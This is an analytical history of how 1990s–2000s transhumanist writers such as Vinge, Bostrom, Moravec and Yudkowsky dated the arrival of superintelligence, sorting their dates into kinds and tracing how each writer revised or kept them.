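# How early transhumanist and singularitarian writers revised their dates for superintelligence

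## Who set the dates, and what kinds of date they were

Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. During the 1990s and early 2000s, a few hundred of them argued, mostly by email, about machines more intelligent than any person, and several gave a year for the arrival of such machines. Only some of those years have passed. The writers were claiming rather different things with their dates, so to judge whether one of them was wrong or changed his mind, we have to know what he meant by the year he gave.

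### The lists and the websites

Much of the argument took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, the main online group of transhumanists in the 1990s. According to *The Subculture*, a history of the group, they were growing from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred when Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. The institute published a newsletter, organised conferences and ran the list.

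Traffic on the Extropians list varied a great deal. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded a count of 24 messages from 21 people, about three a day, for a quiet stretch in late May and early June of that year. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* gives the original list's archive as about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or nearly 45 a day. The better-known members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was seventeen when he wrote his first essay on the subject in November 1996, going by the dates in the Timelines wiki page *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

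These writers belonged to a small circle. In September 1998 Hanson ran a debate on the ideas of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* prints the full invitation list of 34 names, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the statistician I. J. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec, all of whom put dates on machine intelligence at one time or another. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) singles out five people for their helpful suggestions, and all five are on Hanson's list. So when two of these writers arrive at similar dates, the agreement is weak evidence for either date, because they were very likely reading each other.

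In April 1999 Yudkowsky opened a second, narrower mailing list for Singularitarians, by which he meant people who work to bring the Singularity about and do not merely expect it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, offered them a place to trade advice, business plans and money in order to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". He approved each subscriber himself. Anyone who wanted to discuss ethics, or whether a given future was desirable in principle, had to go back to the Extropians. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons, and admitted he would require less dedication from a millionaire.

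Two months later, in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project*, Yudkowsky (1999) distinguished the two groups by writing that "the futurist sees possibilities and a Singularitarian sees goals." This largely explains why some of the dates from this circle look so strange as forecasts, since their author did not intend them as forecasts.

A third list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), started in February 2000 and covered topics including superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. That July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to build superintelligence and later turned to warning about it. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

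Writers posted their longer arguments on personal websites. These can be harder to check now than messages in a list archive, which keep their date and wording, because the owner of a web page can change it at any time. Bostrom added dated postscripts to his paper in 1998, 2000, 2005 and 2008, so readers can follow his changes in order. Yudkowsky (2000) put his long manifesto, *The Plan to Singularity*, online on 1 January of that year. It survives in a copy from April 2001, with a notice near the top that much of it is obsolete.

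### What the dates were dates for

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is the one most people now use: an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills included. It does not matter what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. A company does not qualify, and neither does the scientific community, although both can do things no single person can. They are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.)

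In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, beyond which nobody can foresee events. That intelligence might be a computer, a large network together with its users, people working through very close links to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. This event is easier to bring about than Bostrom's, because the intelligence need not far exceed the human level in practically every field and need not be a machine.

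Kurzweil uses the same word, "Singularity", for a later and larger change. In his *Plan*, Yudkowsky uses it in two senses. One is Vinge's, which he calls the old definition. The other is a goal, that at least one transhuman should exist with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Two people could therefore both predict the Singularity for 2030, and one could be right and the other wrong.

Nearly all of these dates rest on an argument that Good made in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vinge quotes the passage together with Good's view that it was more probable than not that someone would build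 such a machine within the twentieth century.

Yudkowsky's version starts with a seed AI, a program that is less able than a human but can redesign itself repeatedly, using its improved ability each time, until it is more able than we are. This makes an early date easier to believe, because people have to build only the seed, whereas in Good's account they must first build a machine beyond the human level by ordinary engineering. In January 2000, though, Yudkowsky still expected that building even the seed would require an entire industry.

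### Four kinds of date

The simplest kind is a forecast date, as in the invented example "A superintelligent machine will exist by 2010." This forecast fails if no such machine exists by the end of 2010.

How much a missed date counts against a writer depends on how confident the writer was, which a list of names and years doesn't show. Suppose one person gives a 51% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2010 and another gives 90%. That leaves 49% and 10% for it not arriving, so if it doesn't, the miss counts about five times as heavily against the second person. Good's "more probable than not" commits him only to a probability above 50%, so the lack of superintelligence by the end of the twentieth century counts less against him than it would against someone who had been certain.

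A target date is the year by which a writer wants a project done, as in "We should finish the program by 2010." If the program is unfinished when 2010 ends, the team has missed a deadline, but the writer may still have been right about what was likely. In his *Plan*, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target, would have preferred 2005, and added that this was "not the most likely date." He wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology could destroy everyone. A target still involves some prediction, because someone who sets a deadline in earnest thinks it is possible to meet, and critics are entitled to ask whether it was.

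An interval forecast gives an earliest and a latest date, such as "some time between 2010 and 2040." It is wrong if superintelligence arrives before 2010 or if 2040 ends without it, but nobody can show it wrong in between. A critic who quotes only the early end misrepresents the interval as a single date that the writer never gave. A thirty-year interval is much less precise than a single year, so its author deserves less credit if the event falls inside it. Vinge gave an interval of this kind, 2005 to 2030, which still has four years to run.

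Some dates were conditional, such as "ten years after somebody gives us the money." This forecast fails only if the money arrives and ten years pass without a result. If the money never comes, the claim goes untested, so a conditional date is safe to offer, and a vague condition makes it safer. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, attached a vague condition when he told the Extropians that the target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". A year later a list member, Samantha Atkins, pressed him on what was under way. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, listed the steps that still had to come before work could start: tax-exempt status, a design detailed enough for engineers to work from, funding, and the engineers.

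As that case shows, one date can be of two kinds at once. It was a target, and it was conditional.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sort predictions about AI along similar lines. They separate dated milestones from scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (if someone carries this out, it will work) and general claims about the field, and they count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. The scheme has no category for target dates. The closest is the plan, which seems right, since the testable part of a target is the claim that the plan would work. For unclear statements, they recommend finding the most reasonable falsifiable version, and they warn against overstating an opponent's claim or understating one's own. By that rule, it would be unfair to score Yudkowsky's date of 2010 as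 a plain forecast, and too generous to say that it committed him to nothing.

### What writers did with their dates

A writer who has predicted a date can postpone it, move it earlier, weaken the claim, change the event it refers to, keep it as it stands, or stop giving dates. People who tell this history usually say that the believers kept postponing the date.

Vinge (2010) said in *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk at an AI conference, that he still held to his 1993 schedule.

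Yudkowsky moved his dates earlier. In January 2001 an Extropian named Jim Fehlinger recalled that Yudkowsky had first said 2035 (Fehlinger was unsure of this one), then 2025, and now 2008. Yudkowsky replied in the same thread and did not dispute the sequence. He explained the shift and added that his range still ran to 2020. None of these years had arrived, so failed predictions cannot explain the changes. He later stopped naming years.

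Bostrom is harder to classify. In the abstract of his paper, he promised "the case for believing" in superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. In the 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50% and said that in outlining a case for it he had never meant to deny that there was a case against. This can be read as a clarification, since the abstract gave no probability. But a reader in 1998 would probably have thought he considered superintelligence likelier than that, so for readers the postscript weakened the claim.

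Changing what a date refers to is the hardest revision to detect, because the year stays the same. Someone might forecast a human-level machine for 2010 and then, in 2010, point to a computer as powerful as a brain and say that this was what he had meant. Bostrom protected himself against the charge of doing this by giving a separate date for the hardware from the start. In 2005 he could report that a supercomputer had passed the lower of his two estimates of the brain's processing power and, a few lines later, that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough.

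Even when a writer's date moves later, he may not have changed his mind. Suppose a hypothetical writer in 1995 thought superintelligence would arrive between 2000 and 2040, with each year equally likely. His middle date would be 2020. If it hadn't arrived by then, the middle of the remaining years would be 2030. His date would have moved back ten years only because he had ruled out the years that had passed. It would look much worse if he had been nearly certain of 2020 and then, in 2020, became nearly certain of 2030, but in both cases he could be said to have "pushed back" his date.

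Two of the main dates come from outside the mailing lists. In 1988, Moravec gave 2010 as his date, according to Timelines. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts his larger Singularity at about 2045, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's summary in *The Singularity Is Far*. The main dates, including these two, sort as follows.

| Writer | Stated in | Date | Of what | Kind |
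|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | by 2000 | ultraintelligent machine | forecast, "more probable than not" |
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | human-equivalent machine | forecast |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | greater-than-human intelligence | interval |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 2004–2008 (low estimate), 2015–2024 (high estimate) | hardware equal to a human brain | intervals, conditional on Moore's law (the steady doubling of computer power) |
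| Bostrom | 1997 | by 2033 | superintelligence | forecast, put as a "case for" |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | completed seed AI project | target, conditional on an early start |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2008, range to 2020 | the Singularity | interval |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | about 2045 | the Singularity in his larger sense | forecast |

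## Vernor Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030

Vinge's window is the oldest of the main predictions that have not yet expired. He gave the years 2005 and 2030 in a paper he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He had already been using the word "singularity" for years. In a March 2008 interview printed in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he recalled using it on a panel at an AI conference in 1982. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first printed piece on the subject.

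### The forecast and its basis

Vinge took the number of routes to greater-than-human intelligence (AI, networks, close links between people and computers, and biologically improved brains) as a reason for confidence, presumably because only one of them has to work. But the routes are not independent. By his own account, all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware. In notes he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), he remarked that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly. So if hardware had stopped improving in the 1990s, all four would have suffered.

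Hardware had improved steadily for decades. "Based largely on this trend", Vinge believed that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years.

Vinge showed no calculation for his window, but he did report a disagreement about how far computers were from matching the raw power of the brain. It took place at a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a computer company, held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would get there in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the machines might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Counted from 1992, Moravec's estimate gives 2002 to 2032, which is close to Vinge's window, although Vinge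 did not say he based the window on it.

If he did, 2030 is rather early for a latest date. On the majority's estimate, the hardware might not equal a brain until 2032, and Vinge expected self-aware machines to come only after it was substantially more powerful than a brain, because the software would take many false starts. But he also thought that intelligence amplification, his term for improving people through better tools and interfaces, was very likely a much easier road than pure AI, and this may be why the date didn't trouble him.

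Vinge gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" meant 1993 when made in 1963, but 2023 when repeated in 1993. To avoid being "guilty of a relative-time ambiguity", Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

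Naming a calendar year answers only half of Platt's objection. It stops the deadline from sliding, but it gives no reason to think that the enthusiasts of 1993 knew better than those of 1963. Vinge's only support for that was the hardware trend.

### Did the forecast run out in 2023?

By March 2023, thirty years after the symposium, nobody had created greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge's window runs to the end of 2030, so whether his prediction has already failed depends on which of the two dates a reader applies.

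Vinge introduced the years 2005 and 2030 as a more specific version of his sentence about thirty years, so his wording supports treating them as what he meant. He read the sentence the same way later. When McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, quoted the thirty-year line to him and asked whether we were still on track at roughly the halfway point, Vinge answered with 2005 and 2030.

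The critic has a point, though, because "I believe it will occur" is a stronger statement than "I'll be surprised if it doesn't". A person can expect an event by 2023 but be surprised only if it hasn't happened by 2030. On this reading, Vinge's best guess was wrong, but his outer limit has not yet passed. His best guess may even have been about 2013, since he wrote elsewhere in the essay that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty".

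The famous line in the abstract makes yet another claim, that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The means could exist before anyone uses them, and usually nobody can tell that they exist until somebody does, so the line is nearly useless for scoring the prediction. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly changed version for *Whole Earth Review*, has no abstract but keeps both the belief about thirty years and the 2005 to 2030 window.

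Vinge was right about the lower end of the window, since no superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005. Most people in 1993 would have said the same, but he deserves a little credit because an arrival by 2005 was conceivable in this circle. Yudkowsky would have preferred to finish his project that year.

### The sceptics of 1998

Hanson complained that discussions of the Singularity ranged so widely that they seldom examined any one point, and in 1998 he tried to fix this by focusing on Vinge's version. Thirteen of the 34 people he invited sent comments. Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list. Participants argued more about what would follow the first superhuman intelligence than about when it would arrive, but they also disputed the date.

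Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would follow quickly. Human cognitive scientists, he pointed out, already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make anybody much smarter. A machine that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even if a far superior mind appeared suddenly, it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies to change anything. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

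Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, challenged Vinge's timing. He granted that superhuman AI may well appear eventually, if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for a billion years. But he wrote that few people endorsed Vinge's claim that it would appear within a few decades and transform the world within a few years after that, and that the claim needed an argument.

Vinge argued by analogy with the past. Natural selection is slow because it tests changes in the real world. Humans can try things out in their heads first, so they adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Vinge reasoned that computers would run such simulations faster than brains can, so progress should speed up again by a similar factor.

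Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, even though brains ran no faster. Growth then barely sped up during the twentieth century, when computers became enormously faster. Hal Finney, another list member, replied that computers might so far have been too small a part of the world's total thinking to matter. Hanson agreed that this was possible, but said that even if computing power came to drive the whole economy and kept growing at its usual pace, output would double only about every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind.

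I think Hanson's objections are strong against the analogy but weaker against the date, because someone could accept both and still expect a superhuman machine by 2030, followed by merely rapid growth.

Alexander Chislenko's comment concerned the date itself. He wrote that people always fix on whichever quantity is about to peak. They had plotted population and then energy use, and both had slowed down. They moved on to expansion into space, then turned to computer memory and speed before that had time to slow down. He argued that if we can model a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed might give us only "a lot of very fast insects". Vinge accepted the general point. He answered that computing power has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence, which gives an independent reason to watch that curve. His reply is fair, but it supports the choice of trend rather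 than the year 2030.

When pressed further, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, neither of which included a date. The first was that superhuman intelligence was a plausible eventuality if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that progress after that would be harder to understand than past advances. Hanson then gave up, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

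In June of that year, Hanson (1998) argued from historical trends in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in roughly another century and a half, and that a new technology could bring the switch forward only by greatly raising the return on investment. His estimate is for an economic change rather than a superhuman mind, so it doesn't contradict Vinge's window outright, but it shows how far apart two members of the same small circle could be.

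During the debate Vinge also ranked his scenarios by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very sudden Singularity arising from networks of small devices. The second most likely was that no Singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity.

### What would count against him

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In 1993 he wrote that if the sceptics about machine intelligence were right, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. In his 2003 notes, he said that this passage had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that we might get all the hardware we need and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman.

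He expressed the worry as a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. He had already tried out this law in his reply to More. If hardware improves from 1,000 units to 1,000,000, the base-ten logarithm goes from 3 to 6, so a thousandfold improvement in hardware doubles what the software can do. The next doubling would take a further millionfold improvement. Under such a law, the steady hardware trend behind Vinge's date would continue for decades and improve software very little.

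*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes a sequence of events that people could watch for as signs that the Singularity was not coming. In this scenario, large software projects fail in ever more spectacular ways. Customers stop wanting faster hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow it to continue. Research that relies on new computers then stagnates. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wandering about and asking where the Singularity was. He added, for anyone reading the talk out of context, that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future.

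His two talks of 2005 are similarly guarded. In April, Vinge (2005) advised an audience at USENIX, a computing conference, not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated", although his own date rested largely on one. He wanted them to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. In September, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing".

In the September talk, Vinge also distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the whole transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. In 2003 he had said a soft takeoff could take decades, perhaps more than a century. This makes his prediction harder to score, because although a hard takeoff would be easy to date, a soft one could begin before 2030 and end long after it, and then both his defenders and his critics could claim to be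 right. Vinge seems not to have expected this problem. In an interview from around 2011, Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he predicted that it would be "very obvious".

### Did he ever change the window?

Vinge never changed his window of 2005 to 2030. In 2003 he still thought it "reasonable". In the 2008 interview with Orban, he said that progress towards the Singularity had continued "without too many great surprises". Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* (2009) quoted him as saying he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030. Vinge (2010) gave the same schedule to an AI conference.

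Vinge next restated his date when Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, asked whether he still thought the Singularity would happen within 20 to 30 years. He said 2030, the end of his original window. Accepting the 20-to-30-year range would have moved his date to between 2031 and 2041, the kind of sliding deadline that Platt had complained about.

Vinge's reasons for confidence did shift. In October 2009 he told McCauley that pure AI had been "in eclipse" while networks of small embedded computers were doing very well, and he described four or five paths that had each looked the most promising at different times. Having several paths made the date easier to keep, because a disappointing decade for one technology did not count against the whole forecast.

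Vinge repeated his end date of 2030 in Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018). Keeping that date could be reasonable even though half the window had passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 1993 he gave a 90% chance to a Singularity between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly across those years, and 10% to later or never. By the start of 2018, 13 of the 26 years had passed without one, leaving 45 of the original 90 points against the same 10. His chance of an arrival by 2030 should then have fallen to 45 out of 55, or about 82%, which is still high enough that he could reasonably be surprised if it didn't happen by then.

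Vinge did add conditions over the years. Speaking to McCauley, he amended the forecast to exclude catastrophes such as nuclear war. This weakens the forecast little, because everyone would know if the exception applied. The condition he attached in 2018, "if such a development is possible", weakens it more. If 2030 ends with no catastrophe and no superhuman intelligence, someone could defend the forecast by deciding that superhuman intelligence was impossible all along. Vinge had also admitted that possibility in 1993, but he did not make his original window conditional on it. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity arrived after 2030, and he should be at least as surprised if it never arrived.

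Vinge died on 21 March 2024, according to Pesce, in *VALE*, with nearly seven years of the window left.

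## Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom: dates calculated from computer speed

Vinge said his forecast rested on the growth of computer hardware, but he never showed how he got from that growth to 2005 and 2030. Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom started from the same trend, and Moravec and Bostrom also published their calculations.

Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom each estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain. Starting from the speed of current computers, they assumed that it would keep doubling at the usual rate and calculated when it would reach that number. They then added some time for people to work out the software. Computer speed is easy to measure, and there is at least some evidence about the brain, but the time for software is mostly guesswork and causes most of the problems with these dates.

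### Counting the doublings

Bostrom started with the brain's 10^11 (100 billion) neurons. Each neuron has about 5,000 synapses, the junctions where it connects to other neurons. Signals cross each synapse about 100 times a second, and he supposed that each signal carries 5 bits. If every bit counts as one operation, the brain performs

10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 operations a second,

which he rounded to 10^17, a figure that Yudkowsky also used for his own dates. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise. For a low estimate he took Moravec's figure of 10^14. A computer could get by with that little if it imitated groups of a thousand neurons efficiently and did not simulate each neuron separately.

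The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 required a 67-fold increase, or just over six doublings. Moore's law put the doubling time at 18 months, and the latest data suggested it might be as short as 12. The table gives the full count from December 1997.

| Target (operations a second) | Growth needed | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
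|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 67 times | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 67,000 times | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 167,000 times | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's dates for the high estimate fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 almost exactly but don't fit 10^17, so he probably calculated them before rounding. His date of 2008 is about a year later than the calculation gives, but it would match if he had started from a round 10^12.

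His two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but that is only ten doublings, so the dates they give for the hardware are ten to fifteen years apart. The method is attractive because a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain's computing power and still be roughly right about the decade, provided that the doubling continues.

Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, which meant 2012, and that forecasters would then have to ask what was physically possible. He knew of no direct reason why the law should stop holding. But both dates for his high estimate fall after 2012, so by his own standard he could not rely on Moore's law for them.

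Bostrom also warned that these dates were for the best experimental supercomputers. AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for machines as fast. With the full delay, they would get brain-equivalent hardware between 2014 and 2018 on the low estimate and between 2025 and 2034 on the high one. A chart by the writer Kevin Kelly lists Bostrom at 2004, but that was the earliest year in which any computer would be fast enough, not Bostrom's date for intelligent machines.

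### Moravec's retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions a second. He based this on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system and does a similar job to robot-vision programs. By his account, the retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9, instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 100,000 to get 10^14.

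Bostrom told the Extropians about the article in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998), when it appeared that March in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He took his low estimate from Moravec, so the two papers are not independent support for it.

Moravec offered one check on his figure for the brain. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the chess-playing power of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the match was close. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used, so a ratio of a three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

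In the peer commentary printed with the article, Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist who had also commented on Bostrom's paper, doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons rather than volumes, and by that measure the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. He seems to have got this backwards, since a smaller multiplier gives a lower estimate of the brain's computing power. His separate estimate from the structure of the cortex was 10^16, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

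Moravec replied that volume was the better guide. Evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get as much computation as possible from each unit of volume. The argument is reasonable, though it assumes evolution was about equally successful in both places. He accepted that his estimate could be wrong in either direction. Even if Sandberg's 10^16 was right, the extra factor of a hundred would delay the hardware by only seven to ten years.

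### The time for software

Bostrom hoped to copy the general principles of the brain without all its biological detail. A machine would need the right learning rules, a starting structure something like a newborn's brain, and plenty of sensory input, which cameras and microphones could supply. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that scientists were not far from knowing them.

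He worried more about the starting structure, because our genes might specify a hopelessly complicated one. He gave several reasons to think they don't. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the hearing areas of newborn ferrets' brains, those areas became sensitive to visual features. In people blind since early childhood, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. The cortex looks much the same across regions and even across species, and human intelligence evolved too quickly for the cortex to have gained much new genetically specified detail.

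From this, Bostrom made "a wild guess" that scientists would know enough in something like fifteen years, by 2012. The evidence supports the claim that there may not be very much to discover, but not an estimate of how long the discovery will take. To support his estimate, Bostrom pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that better instruments were on the way, which showed how fast the field was moving but not how much it still had to learn.

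He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. Faster processors alone would make the AI think faster, AIs would help to build better AIs, and programmers could copy a skill from one machine to another without repeating the training.

Moravec gave software even less independent weight. He argued that computer power sets the pace of AI, and used this to explain why AI had so far disappointed. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but the typical AI researcher's computer still ran about a million instructions a second, because research groups bought cheaper machines as prices fell. Moravec equated that speed with roughly the power of an insect's brain. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and machines soon began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

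Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, made two good objections. First, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, the field could speed up by firing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend that. Second, he thought Moravec's examples came from a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they believed processor speed limited progress in those fields. They chose problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and there is no particular reason why faster processors should give a program more knowledge.

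Moravec answered the question about firing people with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers each have a computer running at 100 million instructions a second, human-level AI needs a million times that speed, and the price of computing halves every year, so their machines are fast enough in year 20. If the field keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on supercomputers, the machines are fast enough in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through all the trial and error in time. He thereby largely conceded the point, because human trial and error then becomes a separate limit, and he had no estimate of how much was necessary. Hanson added that if extra workers did not get in one another's way, the best plan on this model would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

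Moravec did better on the question of knowledge. He replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and that acquiring it takes enormous amounts of both computing power and information. Developers gave modern AI systems a great deal of knowledge by training them on huge computers, so his view looks closer to the truth than the view that speed and knowledge are separate problems.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, recalled that the Fifth Generation project had boasted about how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that little had come of it. He considered speed necessary but far from sufficient. Moravec said he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

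### Bostrom's four postscripts

Bostrom reported on the progress of his forecast four times. In October 1998 he noted that the US government had ordered a supercomputer for 2000 that would run at 10^13 operations a second. This fitted the faster schedule, in which speed would double every 12 months from December 1997 and reach between 6 × 10^12 and 12 × 10^12 during 2000.

In August 2000 he wrote that things were moving "somewhat faster than expected, at least on the hardware front". His evidence was Blue Gene, a computer that IBM planned to finish around 2005 and expected to perform more than 10^15 operations a second. By October 2005 the fastest computer was a Blue Gene, but it had reached only 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, about a quarter of the planned speed.

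That was still fast enough to pass Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, well inside Bostrom's window of 2004 to 2008. Supercomputers had doubled in speed about every 13 months since 1997. Bostrom's low estimate was almost exactly right about the hardware, but he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI to go with it.

Bostrom's 2005 postscript also gave a much larger figure, based on Blue Brain, a new project to simulate a small column of the cortex in fine biological detail. Simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. If intelligence required that much computing power, the hardware would arrive roughly eight to eleven years later than under his high estimate. Bostrom treated the figure as a possible upper limit, because a machine can probably think without copying every detail of a neuron.

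In the postscript of March 2008, Bostrom put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50% and stressed that he had chosen the word "case" in his abstract deliberately. The word was there before he revised the paper in 1998. Bostrom (1997), dated 10 December, already "attempts to outline the case for believing" in superintelligence within the first third of the century, and it has the same dates for the hardware.

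Bostrom was also more confident elsewhere in the early version. He titled its closing section "Superintelligence is feasible", then renamed it "Conclusion" in the revised paper. In the early version of that section, he wrote that he had given reason for optimism and that the knowledge from neuroscience might arrive "well within ten, fifteen years". He later changed this to "perhaps fifteen years".

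The paper's argument is compatible with a probability of superintelligence by 2033 either above or below 50%, so the 2008 note does not contradict it. Bostrom called the hardware likely by 2025, and he called it not implausible that the software principles would be known by 2012. He gave no percentages, but if we invent figures of 80% and 50% for these, and 80% for superintelligence following in time, the combined probability is 32%. However, 2033 is 21 years after 2012, which leaves a lot of time for the software to be late. Raising the first two figures to 90% and 75% to allow for this gives 54%.

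Bostrom explained the word "case" in the past tense but gave his probability in the present tense, and he did not say what probability he would have given in 1997. Just over ten years had passed without a breakthrough, which should have lowered his estimate somewhat. He may have been above 50% when he wrote the paper and below it by 2008, which would be consistent with his note. The note clarifies what he had committed himself to in print, but we can't tell from it whether he changed his mind.

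### How Moravec's date moved

Of the writers in this group, Moravec most clearly postponed his date, and he described the changes himself. He reviewed his earlier predictions in turn in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, then added the estimates of the brain behind them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Stated in | Estimate of the brain (operations a second) | Machine | Humanlike performance by |
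|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 10^12 | crash programme costing billions | 1988 at the earliest |
| soon after | 10^12 | multimillion-dollar supercomputer | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 personal computer | 2028 |
| 1998–1999 | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | about 2040 |

These revisions initially look like the sliding deadline that Platt complained about. The predicted wait grew from ten years to twenty, then forty, and was still forty a decade later. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also rose a hundredfold.

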